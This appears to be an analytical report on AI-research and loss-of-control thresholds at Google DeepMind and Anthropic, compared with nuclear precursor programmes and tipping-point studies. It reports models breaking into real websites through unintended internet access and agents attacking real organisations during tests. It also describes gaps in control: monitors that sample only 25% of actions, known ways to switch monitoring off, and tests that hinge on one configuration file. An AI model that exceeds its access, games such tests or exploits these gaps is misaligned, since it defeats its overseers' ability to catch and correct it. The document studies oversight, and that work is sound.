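The hacking and biology thresholds mostly concern what outsiders could do with a model. Automated AI research and loss of human control can become dangerous inside the company that built the model, before the model has any customers. This changes the evidence a developer can use. Google DeepMind's framework says that attackers may work harder than the company's own testers to draw out a harmful skill, but that it doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort into AI research than it does. For AI research, it may therefore use its own rate of progress as evidence. This makes the company less likely to miss a dangerous capability because its testers failed to draw it out, but outsiders see only what the company chooses to publish.

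### How Google and Anthropic word the threshold

Google DeepMind has two Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for AI research. A model reaches the first if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the second if it can do all the work of any Google research team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

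Google can confirm the first level only after the model has been used and progress has sped up, so any advance warning has to come from something else, such as the alert score on RE-Bench. The framework also gives no figure for "substantially". Google expects the acceleration to come from whole systems of models built into researchers' workflows, so a test of one model could easily miss it.

Anthropic's policy also has two routes to its threshold, described in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with an AI co-author. The first is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is met if Anthropic sees AI capabilities improving at twice the baseline pace, or expects them to, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress. For this second route, automation must plausibly account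 for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Whether progress has doubled depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares its current pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Suppose the expected pace is 10 points a year on some index and the fastest was 13. Progress of 22 points a year would be more than double the expected pace but less than double the fastest.

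Anthropic's wording differs from Google's mainly in the word "expect", which lets Anthropic declare the threshold met before the faster progress shows up in finished models. The declaration can therefore serve as a warning. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic called the doubling a "potential early warning", according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic is most concerned about a much more extreme danger, in which AI research compounds until one year brings the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in effective scale.

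### Anthropic's threshold from February to November 2026

In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. One objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

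Anthropic updated its threshold before publishing its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, which covered models up to July 15. The report concluded that the threshold had not been met, but SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it "plausible" that the true factor was above 2.

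METR, which had access to the private version, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. It calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

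No one can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on extensive private data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's estimate as roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, and says AI probably caused most of the increase. If earlier estimates were equally uncertain, the top of the range would have passed 2 when the central estimate was only about 1.3. A company could set its alert to trigger when the top of the range passes 2. By August, Anthropic's central estimate was already so close to 2 that almost no safety buffer remained.

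In September, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model's ability to accelerate research was "in line with current trends". A model can be in line with a trend that is speeding up, so this is reassuring only if the trend is steady.

The company's statements changed quickly that autumn as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions of the prospectus:

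- In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- In the first amendment, on November 2, it added that this had already happened in the past. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- In the second amendment, on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold. It had decided this "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models.

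The day before the second amendment, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the filing was about the company's rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than this one model.

Others thought the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra (2026) reached that conclusion on November 6 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, based on METR's public report and Anthropic's policy. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise objected to Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate.

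Anthropic announced the threshold about four months late if METR's suspicion about July was right, and early if the current models really were below it, though outsiders cannot tell how early. According to Zinner, the filing omits the names of the future models, the amount of acceleration the company expects and a date. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave the public unable to check a warning that rests on a forecast.

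The warning also came before Anthropic had clearly finished preparing. The company had planned to have four things in place by the time it reached the threshold: ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development with AI checking them for threats, systematic alignment assessments, and internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes. Mowshowitz judged in August that the company was not close to having all four. In November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

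### Which measures moved first

A leading measure changes before overall progress speeds up, and a lagging one changes afterwards. Anthropic had several measures that could have served as warnings:

| Measure | What it showed | Does it lead or lag? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed programming task | 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, 52-fold by April 2026 | Leads, but covers a narrow skill |
| Staff survey | In February 2026, five of 16 people at first gave answers other than the most reassuring one | Can lead, if staff forecast well |
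| Share of code written by AI | Over 80% by June 2026 | Leads, but overstates the effect on progress |
| Diagnosing past research problems | 62.8% by July 2026, against a mark of 85% | Meant to lead full replacement of researchers |
| Leading indicators in Anthropic's private report | Research sped up by a factor of just under 2 in August 2026 | Lead, but the public can't see the figures |
| Speed of progress on benchmarks | About double the earlier pace, in METR's November 2026 study | Lags |

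Performance on the programming task seems to have risen first. Anthropic asked each new model to make a program run faster. Winsome Marketing reports that a skilled person achieves about a fourfold speed-up in four to eight hours. Claude Opus 4 was just short of that in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview was far beyond it in April 2026. Claude therefore passed the human level between seven and 18 months before the November determination. But the task has a clear goal and quick feedback, so a model can excel at it without being able to choose worthwhile research questions.

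Harder research tasks also stopped setting useful upper limits on estimates of models' abilities. Models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work by February 2026, so the company relied heavily on the staff survey. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper bound on the model's ability. On a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR (2026) later judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

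Anthropic's CoBench tests research skill by measuring how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. Anthropic excluded problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably. On the rest, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. A company that waited for that score would have had no warning of the doubling, because AI can greatly speed up researchers' work long before it can replace them.

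The survey could have given a warning in February. Its 16 participants judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic contacted the five who gave answers other than "unlikely". In the end, 15 participants put the chance below 50%, and one never answered directly. Anthropic at first reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

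METR found several faults in the survey's design. The most reassuring answer available was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. The survey's title and wording also suggested that the company expected to rule the capability out. Because staff checked only the worrying answers, the checks could change a worrying answer to a reassuring one but not the reverse. METR had seen no sign of strong pressure on the five, but its earlier experiments made it doubt that people can judge well how much AI affects their work. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for a very low chance, such as under 1%.

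The share of code written by AI is easier to count. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. METR's estimate of the gain in overall progress was much smaller. The share also has little room left to rise, so it is of little use for measuring further acceleration.

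The rate of progress on benchmarks is the most direct measure of the threshold but also the slowest, because researchers have to make an advance, train a model that uses it and then test enough models to establish a trend. Mowshowitz equates 1.5 points on Anthropic's capability index with about a month of recent progress. If the earlier pace was half as fast, three months at the new pace would put scores only about 2 points above the old trend. One unusual model could hide a difference that small. Model 2, for example, scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 despite being noticeably better for internal work.

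METR suggests tracking how efficient training methods become and how much a company spends on inputs to research, both of which could change before a new model is finished. A rise in one measure would not be enough, since a company might spend more because it hired more people, but a rise in several at once would be a good reason to start preparing early.

### Automated components without faster progress

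In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though it did find that AI was automating some components of the work with people still involved.

These findings are compatible because the parts that AI does not speed up limit the whole. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, and the steps follow one another:

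overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose AI does its part ten times as fast as people:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times |

A company in the first row could have impressive results on individual tasks and still find no significant acceleration. By the same formula, Anthropic could write eight times as much code and progress only twice as fast if programming were about 57% of the work and everything else took as long as before. In practice, the other work may take longer. Winsome Marketing reports that human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as the amount of code grew, so the company added an automated reviewer.

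Automated components are therefore an early sign, but they don't show when the whole process will speed up. The gains grow as fewer slow steps remain. In the table, raising the automated share from 20% to 50% adds 0.6 to the overall speed-up, while raising it from 80% to 95% adds 3.3, though the change is half as large. A developer that has seen little acceleration so far should not assume that automating the next few steps will have an equally small effect.

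Different definitions may also partly explain the difference between the two companies. Google asks whether progress has substantially accelerated, while Anthropic may also count acceleration it expects. Google could therefore share Anthropic's forecast and still correctly report that it had not reached its own first level.

### Tests of stealth and situational awareness

Google DeepMind treats loss of control as part of the same set of dangers. Its lower level, a Tracked Capability Level (TCL), marks where a model might begin to escape human control, and its two levels for AI research mark where the harm could become severe. A model can reach the TCL without being good at research, because the TCL depends on stealth and situational awareness.

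*Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests for both skills. The company's 2025 safety case for Gemini relies on these tests as component precursors. They measure whether a model can work out the steps that scheming requires, not whether it tends to take them.

Apollo Research tried to predict scheming scores from precursor scores, but Google DeepMind needed only to show that its models lacked a necessary skill.

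Outside reviewers of the safety case found that nine of the 11 situational-awareness tests depended on the same configuration file. If a new model learned to look for that file, it could pass most of the tests even though its predecessor had failed most of them. The company would then suddenly lose its argument, even if the model's general awareness had improved only slightly. A more varied set of tests would make gradual improvement easier to see.

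### What must replace the argument after a pass

A model that passes both kinds of test may still be unable to escape control, but the developer can no longer use these tests to rule the danger out. Similarly, a model reaches Google DeepMind's TCL when the company can't rule out that, without further safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control.

The developer then needs evidence that the model is unlikely to try, or that safeguards would stop it if it did. As a simplified calculation:

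risk = chance it is able × chance it would try if able × chance safeguards fail if it tries

As an invented example, suppose a developer puts these chances at 1%, 10% and 20%. The risk is their product, 0.02%. If a later model is certainly able, the first chance becomes 100% and the risk rises to 2%. To bring the risk back to 0.02%, the developer would have to make the product of the other two chances a hundred times smaller.

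Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company periodically assesses the inclinations and abilities of a model at the TCL, the company's own defences, and high-risk internal uses of the model. If the remaining risk is too high, the company adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. The Argon report includes sections on monitoring and preventing harmful actions, the model's tendency to cheat or overreach, and the key assumptions behind the overall judgement.

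It is harder to show that a model is well behaved if it is good at stealth and situational awareness, because it may recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. These skills may also make safeguards more likely to fail, so the three chances in the formula are not independent.

In its August report, as Mowshowitz summarises it, Anthropic first claimed that its models probably lacked strong covert abilities, since they were bad at hiding their reasoning and actions. It also argued that harmful inclinations were unlikely to be both severe and widespread, and that monitoring would probably catch most attempts at harm. Anthropic acknowledged that several of its other claims would fail if the first was wrong.

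Anthropic's monitoring was extensive but incomplete. One AI monitor looked at models' output, and another checked a 25% sample of potentially impactful actions in the most common coding tools. If the second monitor recognised every harmful action in its sample, a model would have a 25% chance of being caught after one such action and a 94% chance after ten, assuming each was sampled independently. This supports Anthropic's argument that a model would probably be caught before it completed a plan that required many steps. The sampling gives much less protection against a single damaging action, or against a model that can identify which actions the monitor doesn't check.

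A second stage of filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it discarded most real cases. Researchers then read around 50 flagged records a week. Mowshowitz also points to a failure outside these checks. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic noticed this only in a later review. The company raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after such incidents.

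Anthropic also knew of some simple ways to switch the monitoring off. It asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, and none named these methods. This is somewhat reassuring about those models, but it is another argument from inability, and Anthropic would have to repeat the test with every new model.

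## Precursor programmes in nuclear safety and the study of tipping points

Only a few AI models have come close to a threshold capability, so developers have little experience to learn from. Two older fields have more experience. Nuclear regulators have analysed near-accidents since 1979, and ecologists and climate scientists look for statistical signs that a lake, a fish population or an ocean current is about to change abruptly.

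In nuclear safety, a precursor is an event at a working plant, such as a failed pump or a power cut, not a test. Carroll (2004), in *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries*, defines accident precursors as events that must occur for an accident to happen. This definition is close to the idea of a component precursor.

### How the NRC puts a number on a near-accident

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979. A review group had recommended analyzing precursors the year before, and the accident at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island plant had just made this urgent. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) explains that the program had a head start because the law already required plants to report failures of safety equipment. The NRC also bases inspectors at every plant and can impose severe penalties,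 so plants report almost all failures.

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a national laboratory in Idaho checks reports against a list of criteria and screens out about 85% of them. NRC analysts review the rest and, where necessary, run the event through a computer model of the plant where it happened.

These models are built from event trees. Each tree starts with a fault, such as the loss of the plant's outside electricity supply. It branches at each safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure, and every path ends in either a safe reactor or a damaged core. To assess a real event, the analyst treats the failures that happened as certain, leaves everything else at its usual failure rate, and adds up the probabilities of the paths that lead to core damage.

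Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses its outside electricity. It has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, the crew fails to restore power in time in one case out of 20. If these failures are independent, then:

chance of core damage = 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1 in 50,000

If one generator is already out for repair, the chance is 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000. The reactor is unharmed in both cases, but the second event is 50 times more dangerous than the first.

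This figure is the conditional core damage probability. When equipment was broken for a while and nothing else went wrong, the analyst instead calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over that period. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives the current cut-offs, which apply to both figures:

| Label | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Precursor | At least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) |
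| Important precursor | At least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) |
| Significant precursor | At least 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |

The NRC includes significant precursors in its reports to Congress. The minimum chance of core damage for an event to count as a precursor can be higher if the event shuts a reactor down, because each plant has its own baseline for a serious but well-understood shutdown. In March 2024 a transformer fire shut down the Waterford plant. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) puts the chance of core damage at 6 in a million, below the plant's cut-off of 18 in a million, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

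Analysts also look for faults that overlapped. If one of a plant's two generators fails its monthly test, they may find that it could not have worked since the last successful test. If the other generator was in maintenance for five of those days, the plant had no working generator for five days, although neither problem looks alarming on its own.

A low figure is only as reliable as the model behind it. Most of the NRC's plant models still leave out internal fires and floods, and the agency finished adding earthquakes only in December 2017. When a hazard is missing, an analyst has to judge whether including it would push the event over the cut-off. Models can also treat two failures as independent when they have a common cause. *The Accident Precursors Project* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004) points out that real events can expose this mistake, because the two failures will occur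 together more often than the model predicts.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a false signal closed a valve that supplied water to one of the two steam generators at Davis-Besse, a new plant in Ohio. The reactor lost some of its cooling, and its pressure rose. NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* records that a relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. NRC records show that the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes.

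But the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, rose to its maximum. According to the President's Commission that investigated Three Mile Island, the Davis-Besse operators apparently relied on this level and wrongly interfered with the emergency water supply. After 20 to 25 minutes they realised that the relief valve was open, and they closed a second valve to stop the leak. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and there were no serious consequences.

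Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island also lost feedwater, and a relief valve of the same kind stuck open. The crew misread the situation, and part of the core melted. Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, wrote the first-hand account *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. In the introduction, the editor writes that the two events started almost identically.

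The industry had several chances to act on the warning:

- Both the NRC and Babcock & Wilcox, which made the reactors at both plants, investigated the Davis-Besse event. Neither told other plants what operators should do.
- An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote an internal memorandum more than a year before the accident. The President's Commission concluded that it could have prevented the accident if the company had heeded it.
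- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, raised a similar concern in April 1978. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply, the President's Commission found, and never passed the concern on to its customers.
- Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors. The company did not tell its customers or stress the problem in its training.
- One of the stuck valves was at Three Mile Island's own second reactor, on 29 March 1978, as an NRC analysis sheet shows.

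The National Academy of Engineering gives a simpler account, in which Davis-Besse's managers learned from the event but shared nothing outside the plant. The commission's account is more credible because the commission investigated the accident directly. It is also more worrying, because the warning reached the manufacturer and the regulator, and both had the authority to pass it on but did not.

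A precursor program might not have singled out this event either. The NRC later calculated its chance of core damage at 1 in 1,000, just enough to make it a significant precursor. It ties with six others for the lowest score among the 36 significant precursors the agency lists from 1969 up to the accident. A cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 (4 in 10) and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in March 1978 (3 in 10) scored highest. An official who started with the highest scores would have had many other events to deal with first.

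The nine stuck valves were a better clue than the score of any one event. If each had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, there would have been less than a 1% chance that any of the nine would cause it. It seems more likely that this score was too low for a reactor running at high power with a crew that trusted the wrong gauge than that Three Mile Island was very bad luck. Sattison recommends ranking types of precursor by how often they occur as well as by how dangerous each one is. AI developers could do the same with incidents too minor to set off an alert on their own, such as an agent using a password that nobody gave it.

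### Fifty-five years of counts

The first major report, published in 1982, covered about 19,400 plant reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. From these, analysts estimated that severe core damage would occur 2.3 times per 1,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have such an accident about every four years. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was about 14 times lower.

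Significant precursors, not counting the Three Mile Island accident itself, have become much rarer:

| Period | Significant precursors |
|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 41 |
| 1980–1989 | 12 |
| 1990–1999 | 3 |
| 2000–2009 | 1 |
| 2010–2024 | 0 |

The last significant precursor was also at Davis-Besse, where workers found severe corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel in 2002. Seven of the 57 significant precursors occurred at that plant.

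The number of lesser precursors has also declined. In its annual report for 2018, the NRC counted 138 over the previous decade. Hunter counted 74 for 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period. In 2024 the plants filed 165 reports, and the NRC analysed 24 of the events as possible precursors. Nine of them qualified, as did one fault that no plant had reported in this way. For 2023, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2024) listed 138 reports and 19 possible precursors.

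Two power losses accounted for about 65% of the risk from all 74 precursors, so the number of precursors in a year is a poor measure of how dangerous the year was. The overall rate showed no trend from 2015 to 2024, but precursors involving diesel generators went up. There were 16 of these in the last three years, which ties the record set in 1990–1992.

Part of the long decline may also come from changes in method. In 2004, Sattison warned against inferring overall risk trends from the program's reports, because the selection rules and models had changed so often. The NRC acknowledges that its simplified calculations before 1992 may have exaggerated some risks. But its early screening dropped many single failures that would count today, so the true number of precursors in the 1970s was probably higher than the official count. The agency concludes that plants have become significantly safer,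 but advises against relying on these figures alone. AI developers have the same problem when they redefine a threshold between models, as Google DeepMind did for biology and hacking in 2025.

Good analysis can also arrive too late. The precursor program skipped the events of 1982 and 1983 to catch up with newer ones, and did not finish analysing the skipped events until 1997. They included two failures of the automatic shutdown system at the Salem plant, three days apart, with a 5 in 1,000 chance of core damage. The NRC now also uses a quicker method, which produces a rough estimate within several days and helps it decide how thoroughly to inspect the plant. The precursor program takes longer and counts everything that was wrong at the time. AI developers could likewise issue a provisional alert within days and refine it later, instead of making managers wait for a full assessment.

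### What the National Academy study found in other industries

In 2003 the National Academy of Engineering brought together experts from aviation, space flight, chemicals, health care and nuclear power to compare their precursor programs. One of their main concerns was the reporting threshold, which trades misses against false alarms just as an alert threshold does. A high threshold is especially likely to miss events that nobody foresaw, while a low one can produce more reports than analysts can handle. For example, a reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers received about 2,900 reports a month and could log only 15% to 20% of them.

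The study recommends linking the threshold to an analysis of the hazard, but warns that a precise definition may be impossible for a new technology. It also says even programs with strict definitions should let people report serious events that don't fit any category.

A precursor is also ambiguous, because something went wrong but no accident followed. People can take it as evidence of danger or of safety, and over time they tend to favour the second interpretation. Insulating foam had come loose and struck the space shuttle on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images, and NASA's engineers and managers came to regard this as inevitable and either harmless or an acceptable risk. In 2003, foam pierced the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this habit the "normalization of deviance". A developer whose models have set off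 the same alert for a year without any harm could easily fall into the same habit.

Companies often fail to pass warnings on to each other. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood its landing instructions near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United alerted its own pilots but had no established way to tell other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the same mountain, killing everyone on board. The aviation industry then set up a shared reporting system, run by NASA rather than the regulator, which could punish pilots.

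Managers may also prefer not to keep records. A company that knew about a precursor and did nothing may owe more in damages after an accident, so some companies pass on warnings only by word of mouth. The study recommends legal protection for people who report problems, but not for those who commit crimes.

The study makes stronger claims about the value of these programs than its evidence justifies. It cites safety improvements in several industries, but states that there was no known comprehensive comparison of the programs' costs and benefits. It also notes that researchers had not properly compared different approaches, such as voluntary and compulsory reporting.

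### Critical slowing down before a tipping point

A tipping point is where a small further change pushes a system into a very different state. Farm runoff may add nutrients to a clear lake for years with little visible effect, until the lake turns green with algae. Reducing the runoff slightly may then not clear it.

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) explained why many such systems should give a warning. A healthy lake recovers quickly from a small disturbance, such as a storm. As the lake approaches the tipping point, the processes that restore it weaken, so each recovery takes longer, an effect called critical slowing down.

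Researchers can detect this from a lake's ordinary fluctuations, without disturbing it on purpose. Let x be how far some measurement, such as the amount of algae, is from its normal level. In the simplest model, called a first-order autoregressive process:

x tomorrow = φ × x today + a random shock

Here φ is the autocorrelation, the share of today's deviation that is still there tomorrow. The shocks are independent of x and have variance σ². The variance of x must then satisfy V = φ²V + σ², which gives:

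V = σ² / (1 − φ²)

| Autocorrelation φ | Variance, as a multiple of σ² | Days to lose 90% of a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 45 |

As φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance almost quadruples even though the shocks are no larger. Stormier weather could increase the variance too, so researchers usually look for a rise in both variance and autocorrelation. They also need many measurements. With only 50, an autocorrelation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.12, so they could not reliably detect a rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

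The signal has worked best in experiments. *Generic indicators for loss of resilience before a tipping point leading to population collapse* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) found that fluctuations in laboratory yeast populations grew larger and slower as conditions brought the populations closer to collapse. *Early warnings of regime shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment that gradually added predatory fish to one lake and used a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the first lake's food web had finished changing.

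Pace, Batt and colleagues (2017), in *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings*, tested whether acting on such a warning could prevent the harm. They fertilised two lakes and left a third alone. They stopped fertilising one lake as soon as the indicators crossed limits they had set in advance. Its algae soon declined to about the level of the untouched lake, while the lake they kept fertilising had a large bloom. AI developers hope to use alert thresholds in much the same way.

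### The case against a general warning signal

Some abrupt changes give no such signal. A large enough shock can push a system into another state even far from a tipping point. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) found no slowing down before the sudden warmings of the last ice age, and therefore argued in *Tipping points: Early warning and wishful thinking* that shocks of this kind caused them. The signal can also cause false alarms, because systems may slow down before gradual, easily reversed changes.

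Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, found a flaw in how researchers had tested the method on historical data. Researchers had usually chosen systems known to have collapsed and then looked for warning signs in the earlier records. To test the effect of this selection, Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems whose underlying stability never changed and picked out the few that collapsed by chance. The usual indicators often rose before these collapses too, falsely indicating an approaching tipping point.

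This happens because a stable system usually collapses only when several shocks in a row push it the same way. In the records, such a run of shocks looks like slow recovery. Experiments avoid the problem because researchers can repeat them and count the cases where nothing collapsed. For the same reason, some AI forecasting researchers have built small networks that could not learn the target skill.

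The method has done poorly on recent field data. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested it on long-term plankton records from lakes around the world and found few changes of the kind the theory describes. Most indicators did no better than chance, and a machine-learning method that had done well on simulated data also did badly.

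Researchers also disagree about whether the signal can be used to predict when a system will tip. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used sea-surface temperatures to estimate that a major system of Atlantic currents would collapse around the middle of this century. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, showed that such estimates depend heavily on the choice of data and assumptions; their own ranged from 2050 to 8065. Slowing down may still be a reason for concern about the currents, but planners cannot use it to work out how much time they have.

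AI developers can't easily use the signal itself, because it requires many measurements of one system that fluctuates around a steady state. A developer has only a few scores for each model and deliberately changes the model between tests. The experimental methods are easier to adopt, particularly setting limits in advance and comparing results with cases where no tipping point was approaching.

### Four conditions compared

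| Condition | Nuclear safety | Tipping points | AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Hundreds of precursors, very few accidents | Many in laboratories, few for the climate | A handful of alerts and declared thresholds |
| Model of the accident | A model of each plant with measured failure rates | A general equation | Partial cost estimates for hacking, mostly expert judgement elsewhere |
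| Who assesses | The regulator | Usually scientists with no stake in the result | Usually the developer |
| Duty to act | Legal duty to report, with inspections and penalties | Usually none | Mostly the developer's own policy |

Even the NRC has too few accidents to check its risk estimates directly, since confirming a risk of 1 in 1,000 would take thousands of similar events. But it can measure failure rates for parts such as generators and pumps, which fail often enough to count, and last year's rates still apply this year because most plants run for decades. AI testers can also measure how often a model succeeds at each step of an attack, but the next model may arrive within months and have very different rates.

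Unlike a pump, an AI model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, or get around a blocked route by finding one that the designers overlooked. An event tree for a cyberattack would therefore need regular revision, and its final figure would deserve less confidence than the NRC's. The tree could still be useful, because outsiders could challenge it one step at a time.

The July 2026 break-ins, in which AI agents attacked real organisations during tests, are the closest thing in AI to a nuclear precursor. They did limited damage and showed which barriers had failed. For each one, an analyst could ask what else would have had to go wrong to cause a disaster and estimate how likely that was, even if only as a rough range.

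The NRC keeps the precursor program independent of the staff who license plants. A plant's owner has 30 days to comment on a draft analysis and must usually support any correction with documents. The owner can't claim credit for equipment or procedures that the plant didn't have at the time of the event. The NRC then publishes the analysis. AI companies, by contrast, decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, although they give outside testers such as METR access to some models and evidence. Independence doesn't guarantee that a regulator will act on a precursor, however. The NRC was independent in 1977, when it investigated Davis-Besse and failed to warn other plants.

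The NRC sends its precursor analysis to the plant's owner for consideration, but the precursor program doesn't force anyone to make repairs. The NRC relies on its inspectors and other programs to deal with poor performance. The law does guarantee that the regulator hears about the event. An AI company's own policy usually determines what must follow an alert, and Google DeepMind's allows the company to respond by moving the threshold. The lake researchers could stop adding fertiliser at once because they controlled the supply and had set their limits beforehand. An AI developer also controls its own training and releases, but it loses money and time to competitors when it stops.
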